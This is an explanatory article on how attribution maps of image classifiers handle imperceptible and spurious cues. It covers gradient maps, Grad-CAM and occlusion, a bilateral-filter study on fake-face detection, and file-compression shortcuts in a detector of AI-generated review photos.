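# Imperceptible and spurious cues in visual explanations of image classifiers, and what makes an explanation human-understandable

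## How visual explanations work and where hard-to-see cues enter

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score or probability for each of a set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog", or "real photograph" and "generated face". A visual explanation is a picture meant to show why the classifier gave its result. The most common kind is the attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap), which gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to the output. Developers use these maps to check whether a classifier has learned the right thing, and occasionally to learn from a classifier that does a task better than they do.

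A cue is any pattern in the image that the classifier's output depends on. When the cue is a cat's ears, viewers can easily understand a heatmap that highlights them. But a classifier that separates real faces from generated ones may depend on a faint skin texture, and a viewer who looks at the highlighted cheek then sees nothing unusual. Such a cue is imperceptible, meaning that a specified group of viewers cannot detect it under specified viewing conditions. The definition includes viewing conditions because a pattern that nobody sees at arm's length may be obvious after zooming in.

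### Five ways to make a map

In a linear classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates it with a linear function near a given image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass computes them all. The resulting gradient map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the score a lot, but the pixel did not necessarily contribute a lot to the score.

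*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works deeper inside the network. A convolutional network applies many small filters, and each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds them up, and sets negative values to zero. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the resulting heatmap has only 14 × 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so Grad-CAM can show which region contains a fine texture but cannot show the texture itself.

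Attention rollout is for transformers, which cut an image into patches. In each layer, every patch gathers information from the others in proportions called attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced the method for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average each layer's attention weights over its parallel attention heads, then mix the result in equal parts with the identity matrix to account for the content each position passes directly to the next layer. Multiplying these matrices through all the layers estimates how much of each input patch reaches the position from which the network makes its decision. They warn that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it also ignores the class in question, so it produces the same map for "real"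 as for "fake".

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of the image at a time and recorded how the output changed. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned this into a search for a mask explanation, in which an optimiser looks for either the smallest region whose blurring or replacement sharply lowers the class score or the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high.

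These methods often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to choices that the user rarely sees, such as what counts as "removing" a feature. For hidden cues, the disagreement matters less than a limitation that all five methods share. Each method outputs a location but doesn't describe the pattern there, so the viewer has to identify the pattern by looking.

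### What people cannot see

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. Under Weber's law, this difference, dS, is proportional to the starting intensity, S, so dS = KS, where K is a constant. If K were 2%, a surface of brightness 200 would have to change by 4 for a person to notice, and a surface of brightness 50 by 1. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) cites the law in discussing heatmaps, as part of its case for steering networks during training towards features that people can perceive. The paper adds that people often miss structure in dark areas. The formula alone does not predict this, since it gives a smaller threshold there, but the law is an approximation and becomes inaccurate in dim light.

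The limit of human vision that comes up most often is poor sensitivity to fine spatial detail. Variation in brightness or colour over a few pixels has a high spatial frequency, and the eye passes on little of it. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) attribute this loss to imperfect optics, the limited density of light receptors on the retina, and the first stages of neural processing. The loss depends on viewing time, and during a 200-millisecond glance the visual system behaves roughly like a blur filter. People resolve colour less finely than brightness, and Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars put the number of colours a person can tell apart at about 10 million, compared with more than 16 million in an ordinary image file. JPEG compression can discard so much data without visible damage because people see fine detail poorly.

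A network has no such filter in front of it. Its input is an array of exact numbers, so 127 is distinct from 128 at any pixel, in any channel and at any spatial frequency. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) had 14 people and 76 networks sort photographs into 16 categories with noise of varying fineness added. Noise harms recognition only at the frequencies an observer uses, so they could compare the bands used by people and networks. People used a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' band was two to four times as wide and extended beyond the human band at both ends.

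### A worked example

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let each lie between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255, the steps of an ordinary 8-bit file. A linear classifier multiplies every value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and converts the total score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). Suppose the image starts at s = 0, which is 50%. Now shift every value by one grey level in the direction of its weight, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. (Values already at pure black or white may have no room to move; ignore them.) Each shift adds 0.01/255 to the score, and together they add

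150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

The probability goes from 50% to 99.7%, and no value has moved by more than one level in 256.

The reasoning comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which showed that in a linear model the effect of such a shift is the step size times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The effect is this large because every input's change pushes the score in the same direction. One-level shifts with random signs would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

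The gradient map of this classifier is a uniform square, with a value of 0.01 at every pixel. Fong and Vedaldi observed that a linear model's gradient equals its weights for any image, so adding the shift does not change the map. Occlusion also produces a uniform map. Undoing the shift in any one of the 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels lowers the score by 0.03 and the probability from 99.73% to 99.72%. Both maps are correct, because every pixel contributed equally and there is no region to highlight. Another variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. When the weights are of equal size, this produces a dimmed copy of the photograph, which looks much more like an explanation but contains no information about the cue.

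*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deep networks are strongly non-linear even within small perturbations, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linearity makes deep networks vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues did show that GoogLeNet, a deep network, is vulnerable, by changing its answer with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. Even without an attacker, a camera or image generator that leaves the same slight trace on every image of one class would give a classifier much the same kind of signal.

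### How much fine detail networks use

The best-known demonstration is *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Haohan Wang et al., 2019; published at CVPR 2020). Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then split test images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and rebuilt a picture from each. For some images, the network correctly labelled the high-frequency picture, in which people can barely make anything out, but mislabelled the low-frequency picture, which looks almost the same as the original.

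The scope of the finding is narrower than its reputation. In an article for AIhub under the same title, Haohan Wang (2020) put the number of images that show the effect at about 600, and denied any claim that networks have a tendency towards high frequencies. The argument is that nothing in ordinary training discourages their use. A second experiment in the paper fits this. At one setting of the split, a network that trained only on low-frequency pictures reached 75% on normal test images, and one that trained only on high-frequency pictures reached 10%, which is chance. (The test images contained both parts, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the second network.)

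Current models still use detail that people do not, though probably less than earlier models did. In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) compared over 150 models and found that the more accurate ones rely less on high frequencies. They measured this by how fine-grained each model's attribution maps are, so any flaws in the maps also affect the result. Wolff and colleagues instead blurred the test images given to a large OpenCLIP model. This raised the agreement between its errors and people's from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people, and cut its accuracy from 78% to 72%. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the model had been using the detail the blur removed.

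In the most recent comparison, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the coarse content of one object with the fine detail of another and asked which object the image showed. People chose the coarse one 79.5% of the time, and four open-weight vision-language models did so between 42% and 60% of the time. The test measures which content people prefer, not which they can see, since they chose the fine detail in a fifth of cases. Studies of what a network's layers contain need a separate caution, because information that a researcher can read out of a layer need not affect any decision. For example, Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, recovered frequency information best from the middle layers of two widely used vision models and less well from the output.

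Hidden cues can also be coarse. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as classifying tissue slides and textiles, where the useful information is in the texture. Their networks depended mostly on a few very low frequencies, which the paper identifies with things like shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%.

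### What a puzzling map can mean, and where removal acts

A map that makes no sense to its viewer can have any of four sources:

- A real cue that people cannot see, as in the worked example.
- A real cue that is visible but spurious: it goes with the label in the data without being part of what the label means. Şirin and colleagues mention the source tag on horse photographs in the Pascal VOC dataset.
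- An explanation artefact, a pattern that the explanation method itself created and that affects the classifier but was not evidence in the original image. Fong and Vedaldi found that an unconstrained mask search is strongly drawn to such patterns.
- Noise from the computation of gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that derivatives may fluctuate sharply from one point to the next for no meaningful reason, and average many maps of slightly noisy copies of the image to smooth this out.

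An imperceptible cue and gradient noise can look identical in an explanation map, both appearing as grain scattered over the whole picture, and smoothing removes both. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the grain encodes real features of the model. Filtering the fine detail out of the image and checking whether the model's score changes might settle the question, but inspecting the map more closely will not.

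People can make a visual explanation cleaner by filtering the input images, changing the trained model (by training it differently, for instance), constraining the explanation procedure, or tidying up the displayed picture. The classifier's output depends on the image and the model's weights, so the first two methods can change what the decision is based on. The last two come after the decision and don't affect it. They are appropriate when the pattern they remove is an artefact or noise, but if it is a real cue, they hide it while the classifier continues to use it.

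Filtering a cue out of the input works only while the filter stays in place, and training a network without one cue shifts its reliance to whatever else predicts the label. In the experiments of Şirin and colleagues, that reliance shifted to higher frequencies, which was an improvement for those tasks.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation shows what the classifier's output depends on. Fong and Vedaldi make it measurable by treating an explanation as a prediction about the classifier ("without this region the score will drop") and counting how often the prediction fails. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect or find convincing. The two differ in the worked example, where the uniform map is faithful but uninformative and the dimmed photograph is plausible but misleading.

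The usual check on faithfulness is the deletion test. The tester removes the regions that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and compares the drop in the classifier's score with the drop from removing the same amount at random. If the map is good, the score should fall much faster than it does with random removal. But the test works only when the cue is confined to particular regions. In the worked example, undoing the shift in the "top" fifth of the uniform map lowers the score from 5.9 to 4.7 and leaves the probability at 99.1%, exactly as undoing it in a random fifth would, so a perfectly faithful map fails. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars ran into this problem with a cue that covered whole face images, and concluded that the test does not apply to such cues. Deletion also produces images unlike any in the training data, which alone can lower the score.

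## Fake faces: filtering the cue out before training

A face generator succeeds when people mistake its output for photographs, so a classifier that tells the two apart may have to rely on differences people miss. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars used this task to test their human perceptibility principle, a proposal to steer networks towards features people can perceive. They had noticed that Grad-CAM and attention maps from fake-face classifiers highlighted quite different regions of the same faces, and that neither gave viewers a visible reason to call the face fake.

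### The principle in terms of sets

Let F be the set of features that distinguish the classes in a dataset. People can perceive some of these features (the set H), and machines can detect some (the set M). A trained network uses a subset of M, called U, to make its decisions. For fake faces, F might contain mismatched earrings, which belong to both H and M, and a faint regularity in the skin texture, which belongs only to M.

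If U and H have no member in common, the network bases its decisions entirely on features people cannot see. Wang and colleagues conclude that no human-understandable explanation of such a network is possible, however good the heatmap. Their remedy is to change U by moving the network from features that only machines can detect towards those that people can see too. This can only work if such features exist and are good enough for the task.

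The condition covers only the extreme case where U and H share nothing. A network that relies almost entirely on skin texture and very slightly on earrings passes it, because U and H share the earrings. Yet a map that highlighted the earrings would badly misrepresent the network.

Wang and colleagues list three ways to steer a network away from imperceptible features. Developers can filter the features out of the images, which is the only method the paper tests. They can augment the training data, for example with copies in which the fine detail varies at random, so that the network learns to ignore it. Or they can add a term to the training loss that penalises the network for using such features.

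### The bilateral filter

An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives nearer neighbours more weight. This removes fine texture but also softens every outline. The bilateral filter, which Tomasi and Manduchi introduced in 1998, adds a second weight for similarity in brightness. For a pixel p with brightness I(p), the new value is

new(p) = Σ w(p,q) · I(q) / Σ w(p,q)

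where the sums run over the neighbours q (including p itself), and

w(p,q) = exp(−distance² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² / 2σ_r²)

σ_s sets how far the averaging reaches, and σ_r sets how much a neighbour can differ in brightness and still count. Wang and colleagues do not give their settings, so the example here uses an illustrative σ_r of 30 grey levels, with equal distance weights and half of a pixel's neighbourhood on each side of a boundary.

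In faint stripes that alternate between 200 and 180, each bright neighbour of a bright pixel has weight 1 and each dark neighbour has weight exp(−20²/1,800) ≈ 0.80. The bright pixel becomes (200 + 0.80 × 180) / 1.80 ≈ 191, and the same calculation gives 189 for a dark pixel. The difference between the stripes shrinks from 20 levels to about 2.

For a white square at 255 on skin at 120, the weight across the border is exp(−135²/1,800) ≈ 0.00004, so each side averages almost entirely with itself and moves by less than a hundredth of a grey level. An ordinary blur would have pulled both sides to 187.5.

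So the filter removes fine, low-contrast detail, which isn't quite the same as removing what people cannot see. The same white square on a pale background at level 240 would fade until it differed from the background by about one level, while fine detail with strong contrast would survive.

### A test with planted cues

Wang and colleagues first tried the filter on a dataset where they had planted the cues. They built 20,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection of portrait photographs. In one class, they darkened rows at regular intervals to 0.9 times their brightness and placed a 15 × 15 white square at a random position. They left the other class unchanged. Either cue is enough to separate the classes, so accuracy alone does not show which one a classifier uses.

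They trained a small vision transformer on 16,000 of the images and used rollout to produce its attention maps. To score a map, they converted it to black and white at 100 thresholds and measured its overlap with each cue's area (the shared area divided by the total area they cover together), then combined the results into one number between 0 and 1.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
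| Test accuracy | 100% | 99.8% |
| Overlap with the striped area | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Overlap with the white square | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The filter moved the network's attention from the stripes to the square with almost no loss of accuracy. An overlap of 0.27 is reasonable for this transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A randomly placed square usually straddles four patches, and a map that highlighted exactly those four would score 225/1,024, or 0.22.

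The score for the stripes is weaker evidence than the 0.00 for the square. The striped area is everything outside the square, over 99% of the image, so nearly any map that misses the square gets a stripe score proportional to how much it highlights. The 0.00 means that the unfiltered network apparently ignored an obvious white block, and the stripes were the only other systematic difference between the classes.

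It is less clear whether the filter stopped the network from detecting the stripes. With the illustrative setting above, it would leave stripes about two levels deep, and in the earlier linear example a shift of one level was enough to decide the answer. The filter may only have made the stripes harder to learn than the square. Showing each network images that contain only one of the two cues would test this directly.

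The experiment also doesn't show that the stripes were imperceptible. Wang and colleagues argue from general facts about vision that people would notice the square more easily, which is surely right. But a 10% change in brightness is large by the standard of Weber's law, and whether someone notices it in such narrow rows depends on the screen and the viewing distance.

### StyleGAN faces

In the realistic version of the experiment, the hidden cue came from the image generator, StyleGAN. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Such generators build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of features. Durall and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, had found that the enlarging steps fail to reproduce the frequency content of real photographs.

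Wang and colleagues made this trace visible with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different fineness, or spatial frequency, and gives the strength of each. They averaged the strengths over all directions to get a single curve of strength against frequency for each image. For 100 randomly chosen images, the curves of the real and fake faces separated clearly at high frequencies. The bilateral filter made that gap much smaller.

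The main experiments used 10,000 FFHQ photographs and 10,000 StyleGAN faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com. Wang and colleagues trained one vision transformer on the original images and another on filtered ones.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 99.97% |
| Filtered | Filtered | 98.57% |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 50.00% |

Filtering lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, raising the number of mistakes from 1 to 43 on the 3,000 images (15% of the total) held out for testing. But the filtered network's maps highlighted features a person can check, such as asymmetrical earrings, odd teeth and eyes, and bubble-like blemishes. The unfiltered network's maps spread over much of the face.

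Wang and colleagues take the 50% in the last row to confirm that the unfiltered network depended on high frequencies. The result is good evidence that the network relied on something the filter removes, but their conclusion is probably too specific. The network was not trained on filtered images, and networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to the cue being tested. A score of exactly 50.00% on a balanced test set also suggests that the network put every image in the same class, which is consistent with either explanation. A better test would swap only the high-frequency strengths of real and fake images, leaving them looking normal. If the network's classifications flipped, the spectrum would be the cause.

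### What 84 viewers preferred

For the user study, Wang and colleagues prepared 100 fake faces, each with one map from the unfiltered network and one from the filtered network. Each participant saw 20 of the faces and chose the map that was "closer to your idea that the image is fake". Of the 84 participants, 69 (82.1%) chose the filtered network's map more often, 13 chose the unfiltered network's map more often, and 2 were evenly split. The filtered network's maps received 71.0% of all votes.

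This is a clear result about plausibility. People were comparing the maps with their own opinions, so they would prefer a map that highlighted crooked teeth whether or not any network had used the teeth. The maps also described two different networks, so people's preference for the second map doesn't make the first network any easier to understand. Someone who deployed the unfiltered detector for its extra accuracy but showed users the filtered detector's maps would be misleading them.

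Participants also reported benefits: 73.2% felt they had become better at recognising fakes, and 91.5% found the heatmaps helpful. Wang and colleagues did not measure anyone's accuracy before and after, and had no comparison group that saw the faces without maps. Seeing 20 fakes in a row, with the knowledge that they are fakes, might give most people the same feeling. (A later section takes up what a user study would need to measure.)

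### A deletion test that came out backwards

Wang and colleagues then ran the deletion test on both networks. The test came out as it should for the filtered network. Removing the top 20% of pixels lowered accuracy nearly to chance, while random removal left it at around 75%. For the unfiltered network, removing the top 20% left accuracy at about 99%, while random removal lowered it to chance.

They attribute this to a cue that covers the whole image. The top-ranked pixels sit together, so deleting them leaves the spectral trace intact elsewhere, whereas random deletions disturb it everywhere. As evidence, they show that the spectra of the damaged images changed much more under random deletion. A second type of network, VGG16, showed a similar pattern with Grad-CAM maps.

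Deleting 0.5% of pixels at random touches about 72% of all 16 × 16 patches, while the same number of pixels in one clump would fit into 0.5% of the patches. But scattered deletions also add fine-grained noise, and a network that uses high frequencies could react to that noise as much as to the loss of the trace. Deleting randomly placed blocks of pixels would have been a fairer comparison. The result shows that the unfiltered network is sensitive to scattered damage, but it is little evidence of whether the network's attention map was right.

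### Can people still see anything wrong?

The principle works only if fake faces have visible flaws that a classifier can be steered towards. The StyleGAN faces of 2021 had them, but generators have changed a lot since then, and recent measurements of people's accuracy at telling fake faces from real ones range from near chance to about 90%.

At the low end, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 54% among 165 people who sorted real photographs from Midjourney images. Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, gives the same figure for US adults and models released since 2025, compared with about 71% for early Midjourney models. At the high end, the 1,664 people tested in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) averaged 85.2% accuracy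 on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 produced in July 2025.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of images. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, while Kim and Kim had each generator write its own prompt from a real portrait and then used the result. Accuracy also depends on the viewer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and found that accuracy fell from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for people in their sixties. People on computers also did 3.65 points better than people on phones. The set H of perceptible features therefore differs between a young person at a desk and an older person on a phone.

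*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for this question because it reports both people's accuracy and the visible flaws in the images. The researchers inspected 100 faces from each of five generators, then tested 524 people before and after a short training session. The figures below are for people who judged one image at a time and were trained on flaws from the same generator they were tested on.

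| Generator | Before training | After training | Flaws in over half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 58.0% | 68.4% | Mismatched earrings or glasses* |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.1% | 79.2% | Hair merging into skin, odd skin patterns, mismatched earrings or glasses* |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 70.0% | 83.3% | Odd skin patterns, unnatural blur around the head, faulty earrings or glasses* |
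| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89.4% | 97.4% | Over-smooth or odd skin, idealised look, unnatural blur, simplified background |
| GPT-5 interface (2025) | 82.0% | 93.9% | Idealised look |

*Among images that include such accessories.

Faces from newer generators were not harder for people to detect, but they had a different kind of flaw. The GAN faces have local mistakes that a heatmap can mark. The faces from the GPT-5 interface had no faulty teeth, eyes, ears or accessories in the sample, and what gave them away was mostly that the whole picture looked too perfect. People can perceive that cue, so it belongs to H, but it has no specific location for a heatmap to mark. A faithful map of a network that used it might cover the entire face, much like the maps that Wang and colleagues set out to replace.

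"Too perfect" may also not be a real sign of generation. Guo and colleagues took all their real faces from FFHQ, a dataset of Flickr photographs, so participants may partly have been separating ordinary snapshots from polished portraits. If so, they would mistake a retouched studio photograph for a fake. Participants made a similar mistake after general training that covered the flaws of all five generators. They began to call real photographs fake, which lowered their accuracy on the Stable Diffusion set from 88.0% to 81.2%.

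The evidence for newer images is thinner. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes the artefacts in pictures from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 as much weaker, which makes low-level texture cues less reliable for automatic detectors as well. People who look for defects still find many in some current output. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants examined 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Most participants found no defect in only 18 of the images with people or hands, compared with 136 of those with objects or scenes. These numbers don't contradict the 54%, because finding a defect in an image one already suspects is easier than picking the image out unprompted.

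### Does pointing out flaws help?

The 2021 survey did not establish whether people improve when shown where to look. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested this by comparing separate trained and untrained groups. In about five minutes of training, participants saw StyleGAN3 faces with the faults described in words (a tooth in the middle of the mouth, hair that meets the face oddly), then practised on ten faces with feedback.

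Among typical viewers, the untrained group caught 31% of fakes and the trained group 51%. Among super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, the figures were 41% and 64%. Some of the gain came from trained people answering "not real" more readily. After correction for this, untrained typical viewers did worse than chance, tending to find the fakes more realistic than the photographs, and trained typical viewers did only as well as chance. Trained super-recognisers were clearly above chance.

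Guo and colleagues saw larger gains, and when 342 of their participants returned five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. So people learn something when visible flaws are pointed out to them, which supports the hope behind the principle, that people could learn from a network's explanations. However, researchers chose the flaws in both studies, so neither tested whether people can learn from a network's heatmap.

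The filtered detector scored 98.57% on StyleGAN faces, while trained people in Guo and colleagues' study reached 68.4% on StyleGAN2 faces. The comparison is loose, because StyleGAN2 is a later generator and the network learned from thousands of labelled examples, but a gap of 30 points makes it likely that the network used more than visible cues such as earrings and teeth. The filter reduced the spectral difference without eliminating it, and it may have left other hidden cues, such as traces of how each image had been compressed.

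### When the filter removes what people use

People can see some high-spatial-frequency cues, though the StyleGAN case might suggest otherwise. Guo and colleagues describe over-smooth skin as skin that lacks high-frequency detail such as pores. People can see pores in a large enough picture, and they do use texture. Of the nine visual cues on the checklist that Kim, Kim and colleagues reanalysed, texture was the only one associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 percentage points, after they controlled for age, sex and device. Mentioning the eyes was associated with lower accuracy.

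A bilateral filter flattens exactly this kind of faint skin detail. Applied to real and generated portraits alike, it would make the real ones look smoother too, and so weaken one of the few visible cues with evidence behind it. StyleGAN3 presents a related difficulty. Guo and colleagues found small oval and diamond-shaped patterns in its skin texture that are hard to see at normal size and obvious under magnification. For that cue, a zoomed-in crop next to the heatmap would serve the viewer better than removal. (Researchers have also tried amplifying hidden cues, in medical imaging among other fields.)

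Even where visible flaws exist, detectors don't necessarily use them. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark what looked artificial in 52 generated pictures and compared the marks with maps from 16 explanation methods. People concentrated on faces and hands, but agreement with the maps was highest for pictures without people. Agreement was also lower for the older generator DALL-E 2, whose flaws are easier to see, than for the more realistic Midjourney. Poletti and colleagues make clear that the comparison measures plausibility. Low agreement could therefore come from the maps as well as from the detectors. They treat the faithfulness of the 16 methods as settled by the papers that introduced them, which is optimistic because a method can be faithful for one network and cue but not for another.

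Explanations in words have the same problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 one-sentence reasons from 19 vision-language models. The best model, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 92.8% on the portraits, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. The reasons sounded human, and the most common was over-smooth skin. Models that mentioned it were right 24.4 points more often than average on generated images, but wrong 77.6 points more often on real photographs. For the most part, models that had answered "AI" described the skin as too smooth whatever the picture showed. The cue still had some value (among "AI" answers, those that cited it were right 12.2 points more often), but a reader could not tell from the sentence alone whether the smoothness had influenced the answer.

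Another option is to leave the hidden cue in the network and display it in a form people can read. In *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection*, Kirui, Cho and colleagues (2026) give their detector the Fourier spectrum as a second input and show the differences between a real and a fake face in separate low, middle and high bands. On the Celeb-DF dataset of manipulated faces, the extra input added little accuracy: their detector reached 99.61%, against 99.42% for a standard image network without the spectrum. They show the bands for only one pair of faces, and the largest differences are in the low frequencies, where photographs have most of their energy anyway. Still, a spectrum curve can show a cue that spreads over the whole image. The curves that Wang and colleagues plotted clearly showed the StyleGAN trace that was invisible in the faces.

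## Review photographs: when removing one hidden cue exposes another

Wang and colleagues put every face, real or generated, through the same bilateral filter. If they had filtered only the generated faces, a classifier could have learned to separate the two classes by traces of the filter. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, ran into this problem with file compression while building a detector of AI-generated product photographs. They measured where the hidden cue appeared after each attempt to remove it.

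The photographs are the kind that customers attach to reviews and refund claims on online marketplaces. Xiao (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes how a court in Hunan convicted a man of fraud for using AI-generated pictures of rotten fruit to obtain over 100 refunds, for goods worth more than 16,000 yuan. A platform that rejects such a claim may have to justify its decision on appeal, so Kuturin and colleagues asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for the detector's result.

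### How a file format becomes a cue

Kuturin and colleagues collected 169,751 real review photographs from one marketplace and used ten image generators to produce 16,776 imitations. The marketplace's servers had converted the real photographs to WebP, while the generated images were JPEGs. The detector receives only the decoded pixels, not the file's name or header, but the pixels still carry traces of the format.

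JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step for one pattern is 10, strengths of 37 and 42 both become 40. In the decoded image, that pattern's strength is close to a multiple of 10 in nearly every block, unlike in an uncompressed photograph. WebP also rounds, but it first predicts each block from its neighbours and uses different block sizes, so it leaves a different regularity.

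Kuturin and colleagues did not test whether viewers can see the difference. At ordinary quality settings and normal size, most people probably can't. The cue is spurious in any case, because saving a genuine photograph as a JPEG doesn't make it fake.

The same defect may affect fake-face data. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection of FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN faces in which all the real images shared one table of JPEG step sizes and all the generated images shared another. A program could tell the classes apart using only the file headers. Wang and colleagues assembled a separate collection from similar sources, so this finding makes it more plausible that their detector used compression but doesn't prove it.

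### Re-encoding one class, then both

The detector uses a frozen general-purpose vision encoder, PE-Core, to turn a reduced copy of the image into a list of numbers. It also uses 44 hand-designed forensic features, which summarise the frequency spectrum and the fine residue left after high-pass filtering. A small network combines both into a probability that the image is fake.

Kuturin and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores about 0.09, the share of fakes in the test set.

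The detector scored 0.9999 when trained on the files as collected. Kuturin and colleagues took this as a warning and converted the generated test images to WebP, which lowered the score to 0.7254. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged images were fake, the share of fakes the detector caught fell from 100% to 34%. No product appeared in both the training and the test images, but this didn't prevent the problem, because real and generated images had the same difference in format in both sets.

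The conversion may have destroyed real evidence of generation. Kuturin and colleagues checked five public detectors, whose scores changed by at most 0.07, but these had scored 0.30 or less before the conversion, so their scores had little room to fall. A better control is a detector they built on another encoder, DINOv3, and trained on the same files. Its score fell by only 0.032, so the converted images still contained enough information to tell the classes apart.

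To fix this, the researchers converted the generated training images to WebP as well and retrained the detector. The new detector scored 0.9976 on converted test images. On generated images in their native JPEG format, its median probability of "fake" was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. A small manual check showed that the detector gave a high fake probability to every file that had passed through the researchers' own WebP converter, including real photographs. Only the fakes had gone through that converter in training, so the detector had learned to use the converter's traces as a new cue.

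For the next repair, Kuturin and colleagues finished processing both classes in the same way, resizing every image to 1,200 pixels on its longer side and saving it as WebP at the same quality. They also dropped the forensic features, which they considered the main means of detecting compression. The median probability for native fakes rose to 0.9999, and PR-AUC on native files rose from 0.673 to 0.854, but false alarms also rose from 0.15% to 0.76% of real photographs.

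Since they had made two changes at once, they trained each of the four combinations three times. The table shows the average PR-AUC on native files.

| | Only fakes re-encoded | Both classes re-encoded |
|---|---|---|
| With forensic features | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without forensic features | 0.716 | 0.857 |

Re-encoding both classes added 0.176 on average, with a standard error of 0.009. Dropping the forensic features made no difference on average, because they subtracted 0.036 when the format revealed the label and added about as much when it no longer did. Kuturin and colleagues therefore put the features back and used the configuration in the top right cell as their final detector.

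The detector in the bottom left cell had no forensic features, yet it scored 0.998 on converted images and only 0.716 on native ones, so the general-purpose encoder alone must have supplied the compression cue. Kuturin and colleagues describe the encoder as barely sensitive to compression, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

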